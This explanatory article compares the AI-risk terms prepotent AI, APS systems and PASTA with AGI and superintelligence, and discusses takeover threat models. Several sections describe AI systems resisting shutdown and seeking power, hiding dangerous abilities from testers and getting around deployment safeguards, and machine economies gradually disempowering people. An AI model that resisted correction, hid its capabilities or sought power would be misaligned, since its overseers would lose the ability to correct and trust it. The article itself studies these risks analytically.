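# Prepotent AI, APS systems and PASTA: defining dangerous AI by the properties that make it dangerous

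## Why did researchers want words other than AGI and superintelligence?

Researchers concerned with AI risk coined the terms prepotent AI, APS systems and PASTA between May 2020 and August 2021 to describe future AI systems that could transform the world or end human control over it. Each term is defined by particular features that would make a system dangerous or momentous, and none requires a system to match the human mind in every ability.

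Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, introduced "prepotent AI" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which CHAI announced on 30 May 2020. The term means AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way no group of humans could stop or reverse. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy introduced "APS systems" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* These are systems with advanced capabilities that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would let them do. In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky, of the same foundation, introduced "PASTA", short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. It refers to one AI system, or many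 together, able to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

The idea of an existential catastrophe lies behind all three terms. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to machines. Critch uses "existential risk" only for extinction in a podcast interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) discusses at length. People disagree much more about which futures are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is.

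### The older vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is the best known and loosest of the older terms. In 2016, Wikipedia defined it as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not Wikipedia's, because many of the intellectual tasks people do are unpaid. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) lists about twenty published definitions of AGI as a level of task performance, and puts OpenAI's in a different category.

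Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. His 1998 definition included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which it would surpass the best human brains.

Surveys of AI experts use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it has two definitions. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a much stricter definition, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". The two sets of forecasts are therefore about different events.

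Forecasts have not been stable even under the stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the aggregate forecast in the 2023 round of the survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corresponding date for "full automation of labour", which is defined by occupations rather than tasks, was 2116. The gap is strange because, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate. Carlsmith, looking at the same pattern in the 2017 survey, called the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

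The term "transformative AI" drops the comparison with humans. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in three ways. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the jobs that employ most of the world's full-time workers, or that earn more than half the world's wages, at about what the humans cost. The third way was for AI-centred technology to drive the transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons conceivably could.

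One of Karnofsky's examples shows that an AI system can be transformative without being AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. Suppose a system reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technology speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but it is bad at most other jobs, such as running a restaurant or teaching ten-year-olds. It is not AGI as Wikipedia defines it. It fails both definitions of HLMI because it can't do most professions, and it is not superintelligence because it doesn't outperform humans in virtually all domains. A government that waited for AGI before taking an interest would therefore miss a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

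AGI could also exist without transforming society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when society later changes measurably. A company might build an AGI and keep it internal for legal or strategic reasons, and nothing like an industrial revolution need follow until the system left the company. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

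### Too vague, and too demanding

The people who coined the new terms thought "AGI" and "superintelligence" had no exact meaning and described AI more capable than it would need to be to cause a catastrophe. A term can have either problem without the other.

Carlsmith argues, mostly in footnotes, that the terms are vague. "Human-level AI" might mean a single system that is, in some generic sense, as intelligent as a human. It might mean a system that can do anything a given human can, which leaves open whether that human is average, the best there is, or just anyone. Or it might mean that machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers. This last meaning matches HLMI, and Carlsmith prefers it. For superintelligence, the problem is with a related idea, a system whose cognitive performance exceeds that of all human civilisation. It is unclear how to measure that, and civilisation's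 own abilities keep changing.

AGI is the most ambiguous term. Carlsmith notes that some writers use it as a synonym for human-level AI, while others mean a human-like ability to learn or a particular method of building systems. The usual contrast with "narrow AI" adds to the confusion because it conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. For example, if a model picked up ten thousand skills in training but can't learn any more, it is unclear whether it counts as general. And sometimes, Carlsmith writes, people who say AGI just mean something like "you know, the big AI thing; *real* AI; the special sauce".

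Five years later, the meaning of AGI was hardly clearer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute in 2023, when a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, while other commentators deny that AGI will ever come. Many of the definitions come from the companies that build the models, which does little to make them more consistent.

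Still, vagueness alone is a weak reason to give up a word. Maas observes that nobody has settled the boundaries of "the environment" either, yet environmental policy still functions. There is also a case for keeping "AGI" in public use, because leading AI companies name it as their goal and the public needs a word for that goal to hold them to account for it.

The complaint that the old terms set too high a bar is harder to answer than the complaint that they are vague. It also explains why Carlsmith did not use HLMI, even though he considers it the more precise threshold. He left it out of the argument because AI could threaten human control without reaching it.

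*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already objected that the terms "human-level AI", "HLMI" and "AGI" all direct concern towards systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Critch and Krueger built their terminology on that objection. They grant that superintelligence is convenient for arguing that AI could endanger humanity in principle, since it seems physically possible and would plausibly be enough to do so. But its definition includes many abilities, and a system could be dangerous without some of them, such as general wisdom, which seems unnecessary. Critch and Krueger prefer to start from "minimum viable existential risks", smaller sets of abilities that might suffice on their own, such as very fast self-replication or a talent for manipulating whole nations.

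Critch and Krueger also avoided "superintelligence" because of the argument associated with it. In arguing that a superintelligence would be unstoppable, Bostrom seems to assume AI systems that behave roughly like rational agents, choosing actions to further their goals. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would still apply if the dangerous technology were a tool or a group of interacting programs, with nothing in it that anyone would call an agent.

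On his page presenting the report, Critch describes prepotence as "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" but enough to pose a substantial existential risk. CHAI adds that it is likely to arrive before superintelligence. If so, anyone who watches only for superintelligence will notice the danger too late. The word "weaker" needs some care, however, because a superintelligence that people could still switch off would not be prepotent. Superintelligence therefore implies prepotence only if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could not be stopped.

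This complaint doesn't apply to "transformative AI", a term Karnofsky designed in 2016 to include systems that lack many human abilities. Carlsmith's reason for not settling on it is that transformation of that sort is "the result, not the cause". AI that disempowered all of humanity would count as transformative by definition, so the term doesn't help us work out whether any AI will do so.

By 2021, Karnofsky had also moved from a term for an enormous effect to a term for one thing that might produce it. He said he introduced PASTA partly to get rid of "some unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, because "something narrower" would be enough to make this the most important century in history. He did not list the baggage, but it probably included the question of whether AI would have human-like consciousness and emotions, which his 2016 essay had set aside. PASTA closely resembles the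 clause about scientists in the detailed 2016 definition.

### Four kinds of definition

Maas offers a way to sort all this vocabulary, according to what each definition looks at.

Some definitions, usually including those of AGI and superintelligence, classify a system by its form, meaning the kind of intelligence it has. These are poorly suited to discussing harm because a system can do a great deal of damage without being general, while people still treat "real AGI" as something about to arrive. Other definitions classify a system by how it is developed. Examples are whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, and "frontier model" when it means a model trained with more than a set amount of computation. These terms tie policy to current guesses about how advanced AI will be developed, which may be wrong.

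Transformative AI is the standard example of a definition based on effects on society. Maas has a similar worry to Carlsmith's about this kind of definition, that people may be able to apply the label only after the systems have spread through the economy. The remaining kind of definition is based on a critical capability, a specific thing a system can do that would matter enormously regardless of how the system works inside. Maas puts HLMI in this group because of its economic importance, and thinks the approach may be the most promising for regulators, although nobody can be sure of having listed every dangerous capability in advance.

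A single word can belong to more than one group. Maas lists OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, among the definitions based on effects on society.

All three new terms go under critical capabilities, PASTA with the scientific ones and the other two with the hazardous ones. This is clearly right for PASTA, which Karnofsky defines by the work it can do, leaving open how it operates and what happens to the world afterwards. Prepotent AI fits badly because its definition mentions no capability, only an outcome in which AI has transformed the Earth and humanity cannot undo the change. Critch and Krueger describe prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, so Carlsmith's objection to transformative AI applies to it too. Carlsmith defines an APS system partly by its abilities and partly by its internal workings, including how it arrives at its actions and what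 its model of the world contains.

Applying each definition takes different evidence. To judge whether an AI is prepotent, someone would have to predict how the world would respond to its deployment, which may not have happened yet. Recognising an APS system takes some knowledge of how it plans. For PASTA, it might be enough to visit laboratories and check whether the people there still had work to do.

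## What is prepotent AI, and why would it be dangerous?

Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI by how much it would change the Earth and whether people could stop it. In ordinary English, "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant. The term doesn't imply that the change would be good or bad, so a prepotent system could in principle be benevolent.

"At least as impactful as humanity" compares the system's effects with everything people have done to the planet so far, including farming and industry. This is a higher bar than for transformative AI, which only has to match the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Critch and Krueger blur the difference when they describe prepotent AI as transformative AI that humanity cannot stop. If an AI set off changes as large as the Industrial Revolution and nobody could stop them, it would be prepotent by that description but might not meet the formal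 definition.

A system is "unstoppable to humanity" if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse its effects, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. The condition about agreement matters because much of the damage people do to the planet continues only because they can't agree to stop. Governments have found the coal industry hard to curb, but it isn't unstoppable in this sense, because coal burning would end if everyone agreed to give it up. Changing the form of the transformation a prepotent system causes doesn't count as stopping it. The web page that presents Critch and Krueger's report has a looser version, in which turning the AI off is "impossible or very difficult", which would include systems that humanity could still stop with great difficulty.

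Whether an AI system is unstoppable depends on people as well as on the system itself. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which a system becomes unstoppable without changing, because a conflict between humans destroys the resources or the cooperation they would need to control it.

### Three routes

Critch and Krueger think that prepotent AI is probably possible, since there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at controlling their environment as anything could be. They name three kinds of ability that might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

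Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. A system with this ability might build prepotent systems, or it might expand its own activities until people could no longer contend with it, much as other animals cannot hold back the spread of human industry.

AI systems with high replication speed could copy themselves and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus, which can kill a large animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus doesn't need to be more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI could overwhelm people even if it were very bad at most of what they do.

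The comparison with a virus shows that, in principle, an AI could be prepotent without general intelligence, but it doesn't show how likely that is. A virus enters a body that already contains the machinery it needs to reproduce. Software can copy itself onto existing computers, but to consume the Earth's resources it would also need mines, factories and power stations, and running those takes a wide range of skills. An AI that became prepotent this way might need to be much more versatile than a virus.

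Social acumen is the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the "highly influential natural language outputs" of one person. This shows how much harm words can do, but it is a poor example of prepotence because other countries defeated the regime. An AI that held power only by persuading people also wouldn't be unstoppable, as the definition requires, because it would lose that power once everyone suddenly agreed to stop it. Manipulation leads to prepotence only if people have already handed over whatever they would need to resist.

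### What people could still do at each stage

Prepotent AI might be good or bad. Critch and Krueger define misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions that the human species cannot survive, although "misaligned" usually means at odds with human values. A system that kept billions of people alive in permanent misery would therefore not be MPAI, even though the result would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

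All MPAI is prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative. This nesting implies an order of events. If T_trans, T_prep and T_MPAI are the moments at which the world first has a transformative system, a prepotent system and MPAI in deployment, then

T_trans ≤ T_prep ≤ T_MPAI.

After T_trans, a huge change to the Earth is coming, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. After T_prep they can't, though they may be able to steer it somewhat. After T_MPAI they can no longer prevent human extinction, even if nobody has died yet.

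All three moments coincide if someone releases a system that is already MPAI. They can also be far apart, because a system may acquire these properties long after its release. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks one key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. A different group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. The system finds and uses the algorithm and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent AI.

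After T_prep, people could no longer correct a mistake by switching the system off, so their survival would depend on steering something they couldn't stop. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take such a risk instead of building highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. One difficulty is that somebody would have to enforce that choice on everyone else. If the enforcer were an AI system that nobody could disable, it might well be prepotent itself.

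Critch and Krueger also describe a category between prepotent AI and MPAI, which they call extinctive AI. With extinctive AI, humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does. They say this category may be very important, but they set it aside.

### Weak systems with terrible effects

According to Critch and Krueger, any AI system that humanity cannot survive is prepotent. To test this on a system that isn't powerful at all, suppose a simple program that watches for incoming missiles mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and launches a nuclear arsenal, and the war and nuclear winter that follow kill everyone. The program has none of the three abilities above, and a technician could have unplugged it a minute before the launch.

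The definition can cover this case, because a system can become prepotent after it is deployed. When the missiles launch, the program's effects become unstoppable and unsurvivable, so T_prep and T_MPAI coincide. But "very powerful" is an odd description of a program when all the danger came from what somebody connected it to. It is also debatable whether the program or the people who installed it brought about the war, and Critch and Krueger leave the exact meaning of "bring about" open.

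If an AI released a pathogen that killed every human but left the forests, oceans and cities intact, it would not obviously have changed the Earth as much as farming and industry have. It would be prepotent only if human extinction itself counts as a transformation of that size. That assumption is reasonable, but it isn't explicit in the definition, and without it some unsurvivable AI would not be prepotent.

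### The Human Fragility Argument

Nothing said so far shows that prepotent AI would be likely to kill anyone. For that, Critch and Krueger offer what they call the Human Fragility Argument, which can be set out as follows:

1. Humans can survive only under very specific physical conditions.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore unsurvivable.
3. A prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop it.
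4. Unless someone works to make the AI safe, there is no particular reason why the state it produces should be one of the survivable ones.
5. So deploying a prepotent AI without such work would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

The conditions humans need to survive include oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature and pressure, low radiation, and the absence of many poisons. Machines can tolerate a much wider range of conditions, and already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger accept that any one path to disaster is unlikely, but there are many paths. If there were ten conditions, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the same precautions protected all ten conditions, the failures would not be independent, and the overall risk could be close to 10%.

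The fourth step is the most doubtful. Critch and Krueger defend it by comparing an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But companies design and test AI rather than generating it arbitrarily, and they try to sell it to customers who need a habitable planet. The AI would also start on a planet that is already habitable, so it would have to change the conditions humans depend on by enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

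The definition compares the AI's impact to humanity's own transformation of the Earth, which humans survived. A large, haphazard change is therefore not enough on its own to kill us. People probably survived because they had to live in the place they were changing. When they polluted their air or water, they suffered and had a reason to stop. Machines that don't need air or water would not have that reason, so the point about machines working on Mars matters more to the argument than the point about random planets.

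Critch and Krueger largely concede the objection about design. They say that the danger depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. They don't claim to know how much effort would be enough. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex and tightly coupled systems. But they also cite research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident, although a system that nobody could ever switch off would have to remain safe for much longer than that.

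The argument therefore shows that deploying prepotent AI without safety work would be reckless, but not that careful developers would fail. CHAI described the existential threat from prepotence as "substantial (arguably inevitable)" when it announced the report, but the argument doesn't support "inevitable".

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar argument in a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), saying that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable". He also argues that an AI would transform the world because it could achieve most objectives better in a transformed one. Critch and Krueger don't need this step because a prepotent AI transforms the world by definition, but their argument therefore can't establish whether anyone is likely to build one.

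### Recognising prepotence in advance

Critch and Krueger sort the ways misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) might enter the world by what its developers know and want. There may be no single team responsible for it. If there is one, the team may not realise that the system is prepotent, or that it is misaligned. The system may be released by accident or stolen, or somebody may release it on purpose, out of indifference or malice, or because a confusing moral argument persuaded them.

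Failing to recognise prepotence is especially dangerous because it undermines the developers' safety work. If they believed they could always shut the system down, they may have spent little time on what would happen if they couldn't. The Human Fragility Argument is then stronger, because nobody planned for the system's unstoppable effects.

Testing might not reveal that a system is prepotent. If developers reject every system that displays a dangerous ability, they may select systems that have the ability but don't display it. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to get around safeguards against deploying prepotent systems. Critch and Krueger note that this could look like intentional deception, but that the problem exists whether or not the system has intentions. They call for a rigorous scientific theory of how to recognise prepotence.

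Such a theory is hard to imagine. Developers can test whether a system copies itself or manipulates people, but not how well the rest of the world would resist it. Only deploying the system and failing to stop it would show conclusively that it is prepotent.

Predicting the combined effect of several groups' work would be harder still. Critch and Krueger worry that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", meaning algorithms and hardware that are harmless separately but could together produce MPAI. They want trusted assessments of what people could build by combining publicly available parts. In an online discussion of the report, *AI research considerations for human existential safety*, a reader wondered whether anyone could make such an assessment without basically knowing how to build the dangerous system. If not, the assessors would create some of the danger.

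### Why the definition leaves out agents

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate, compete or ignore one another, and they may have different owners. Prepotence depends on a system's effect on the world, so we can judge whether a system is prepotent without settling whether it wants anything.

This is also why Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation. People hand tasks to machines, and to do so safely they have to understand the machines, instruct them, and regain control if something goes wrong. The more usual term, "alignment", works reasonably well for one system serving one person, but its meaning is less clear when thousands of systems serve millions of people who want different things. Critch and Krueger expect that situation to arrive soon after anyone learns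 to delegate effectively to a single powerful system, because outsiders would want a share in the system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, and rivals would copy it.

Catastrophe could then occur even if every system did what its owner wanted. Pollution is a parallel, since each driver gets to work on time but their cars together dirty the air everyone breathes. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch said existential risk was most likely to come from side effects of this kind, produced by many AI systems and many competing stakeholders. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* was a response to that interview by a reader who had always assumed that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. The reader came to see that this doesn't follow, and suspected that many people in the field had made the same assumption.

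Critch also argued in the interview that companies will align single systems anyway, because they can't sell a powerful AI that doesn't do what anybody wants, but that nobody has the same incentive to manage the side effects. But a product may sell even if it works much less well than safety requires. And although no company profits from preventing shared harms, governments have regulators and treaties for that purpose. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They also mention an example that supports Critch's concern, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing automated trading systems made the stock market suddenly collapse.

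To show how such interactions might get out of control, they imagine that in ten years half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they do today. The results might be wonderful, but the fastest-growing industries might also wreck the environment before anyone could react, or people might use their new abilities to seize power. The example is persuasive largely because the jump is so big. If AI improved slowly, institutions would have time to adapt, and the case for expecting disaster would be weaker.

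### Losing control gradually

Krueger's later work addresses the possibility that slow progress would not save us. It builds on a scenario in the 2020 report in which the economy no longer needs people. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first ones with raw materials. Eventually the corporations can sustain and expand an economy among themselves. People then have nothing to offer in trade, so they have no influence over what the corporations do. Critch and Krueger say that this machine economy could be prepotent as a whole, although nobody decided to deploy it. They also think it would probably be misaligned, because its waste and resource use would endanger humans unless the corporations chose to protect them.

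The Human Fragility Argument best fits a machine economy. A company that builds a single prepotent system will presumably make some effort to keep its customers alive, but no one is in charge of a machine economy as a whole, so there may be no coordinated effort to keep people alive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, develops the idea much further. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, boycott and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems can't run without human beings, a reason that is easier to overlook. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of that output. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply,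 that dependence would disappear, along with much of the reason to look after people. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. For instance, people who lose their wages might ask the state to redistribute wealth. But they would then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, while companies that profit from AI use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

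The paper has a lot in common with the machine economy scenario. Disempowerment requires neither a coordinated grab for power by AI systems nor any action by an agent. It can happen even if each system does exactly what its owner asks. The paper credits Critch and Krueger's report with urging researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a broader outcome than misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI). In "relative" disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less say over the direction of the economy and the state. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't reduce the quality of life, whereas Critch and Krueger's definition of misalignment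 required conditions that humans can't survive. Critch was still thinking in terms of extinction in a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, where he estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

The newer account also relies less on comparisons with random planets. Competition pushes the world towards whatever is efficient without people, and that direction can be bad for humans without being arbitrary. This largely avoids the objection that people design AI systems on purpose, because nobody designed the harmful result.

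It is much harder to say when such a process becomes prepotent. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process with no deployment event, in which no single advance in AI has to be transformative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event. During most of the process, people could still stop it if they all agreed to, so by Critch and Krueger's test nothing prepotent would exist yet. But competition stops them from agreeing. If they kept failing to agree until they died out, the AI responsible would be extinctive, the category that the 2020 report set aside.

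The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that people would fail to agree. On Jedlička's reading, accounts of gradual catastrophe include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but leave out any that would improve them. Society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition in these accounts, although history suggests there would be conflict. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors empty a bank they think will fail, so the fear of losing control to AI could change politics well before AI does.

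Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect weak resistance. Individuals and companies that hold out against AI will lose to those that don't, and a state with automated police could put down protests before they had any effect. But until the police are automated, governments still depend on workers who can strike and soldiers who can disobey, so Jedlička's objection is strongest during that period. Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still possible, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for it.

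## What makes something an APS system?

Critch and Krueger left agency out of their definition so that it would cover an economy of machines that nobody controls. Carlsmith made agency central to his because he is concerned with systems that work against the people trying to correct them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A machine that plans well and is trying to keep its power could anticipate attempts to correct it.

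An APS system must have all three properties in its name: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Each supports a different part of a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

### Advanced capabilities

An AI system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high level, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This condition is meant to exclude systems whose attempts to gain power would not pose a serious threat.

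A system can qualify through hacking alone, even if it is bad at most jobs. It can also consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they almost fully automate the tasks in question. The standard also depends on the state of the world, because the power that a skill brings changes over time. Superhuman hacking, for instance, brings less power once defenders have superhuman software too. Carlsmith accepts this imprecision and invites readers who dislike it to substitute a stricter threshold.

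### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that further its objectives, and then carries those plans out. Carlsmith's standard examples are a person planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, and a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. Both use beliefs about cause and effect to choose actions whose results score well by some criteria. Carlsmith's argument needs this property because the usefulness of power can only influence a system that chooses its actions for their results.

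Carlsmith specifies planning as well as agency because people use the language of agency loosely. They will say that a microwave is "trying" to warm the food, but not that it is planning to. A system doesn't need any particular mechanism to meet the planning condition, as long as its workings are close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, as we do with each other.

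The definition requires much less than many people associate with a dangerous AI agent. The system does not have to maximise expected utility or contain an explicit formula for its goals. Its goals do not have to be simple, long-term or constant across situations, and it may have none between tasks. It does not have to modify itself or keep learning after release. Nor does it have to act directly on the outside world, since a system that only answers questions can plan how to answer them.

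An agentic planner also doesn't have to be a single unified system. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these programs has running the company as its objective, but together they form an agentic planner. Carlsmith included several of these clarifications in response to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services instead of one powerful agent. The example shows that a system built from such services can still be agentic.

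The definition is broad enough that some modest systems satisfy it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, is an agentic planner. So are AlphaZero, the Go program AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith could tell in 2021, various self-driving cars. A thermostat is not an agentic planner, because it switches the heating on at a set temperature without modelling what will follow. Forest fires don't qualify either, although they bring about one kind of outcome so reliably that they satisfy many other proposed definitions of agency.

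Carlsmith leaves some cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out long and flexible strategies, but it is unclear whether it represents their distant consequences. A language model such as GPT-3 might plan while it generates text, and the text alone wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But a model doesn't count as planning merely because it writes out a plan. A model asked for an excellent business plan may produce one without choosing any of the words to make the business succeed.

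### Strategic awareness

An agentic planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world. Carlsmith offers two test questions: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system can answer these about as well as a human could, and it uses the same knowledge when it plans.

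AlphaGo fails because its model of the world covers only the Go board. It would play better on a bigger computer, but its model doesn't include computers. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they combine a fairly crude route map with short-term predictions about traffic. A language model might answer both questions very well and still fail, if it doesn't use that knowledge in any planning it does. An examiner could therefore test for the knowledge by asking questions, but would need some insight into how the system chooses its actions to test whether it plans with that knowledge.

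### From planning to power-seeking

These properties matter because of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that some things are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Nick Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith treats them all as forms of power.

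His version of the hypothesis concerns misaligned behaviour, by which he means unintended behaviour that results from a problem with a system's objectives. (Critch and Krueger's "misaligned" instead meant that humans could not survive the outcome.) If an AI loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned. If it was trying to do something other than make money for its owner, it is misaligned. The hypothesis is that when an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of the wrong objectives, we should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. The reasoning goes like this:

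1. The system chooses actions that it expects to promote its objectives.
2. Power would promote those objectives, because having more options makes it likelier that a preferred outcome is within reach.
3. The system's model of the world is good enough to show this.
4. So the system will tend to choose plans that gain or keep power, unless something in its objectives or its way of planning prevents it.

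A simple version of this behaviour appeared in an OpenAI experiment, in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide and seek in a virtual world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and then to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. This is weak evidence about APS systems, because it is unclear how much the agents planned, and nobody was trying to discourage them from seizing things.

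Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that may have exceptions. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid might have a flaw in its objectives that leads it to send power to only one of the two towns it should serve. It might plan cleverly to supply that town but never consider hacking into more computers or resisting its operators. Training might encourage this, since developers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they saw. But this seems to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking opportunities that its own model of the world revealed.

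### Removing the properties one at a time

The argument that a system would seek power because power is useful depends on agentic planning. A language model might know more about hacking than any human and be able to describe exactly how a machine might escape its owners. But if it picks each word because the word is a likely continuation of the text, and not because of what the word will bring about, the usefulness of power has no effect on what it writes. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that the ability to plan isn't enough, because planning also has to drive the behaviour in question.

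Without strategic awareness, a system can choose actions for their results but can't see that power would improve those results. AlphaGo, for example, will never plan to acquire a bigger computer. But the hide-and-seek agents took control of the resources around them without understanding the real world at all. Removing strategic awareness therefore prevents only the power-seeking that a system arrives at by reasoning, not power-seeking habits that training has rewarded. Trial and error is a poor way to learn something like overthrowing a government, though, because a system would probably get few attempts.

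A system that plans can still seek power without advanced capabilities. A mediocre planner could realise that more money would be useful and try to steal some. But it doesn't follow that such a system threatens humanity, because people would probably catch it and correct the fault.

### Useful, but not necessarily pursued

The step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek power" has attracted the most criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation combines two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob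 a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

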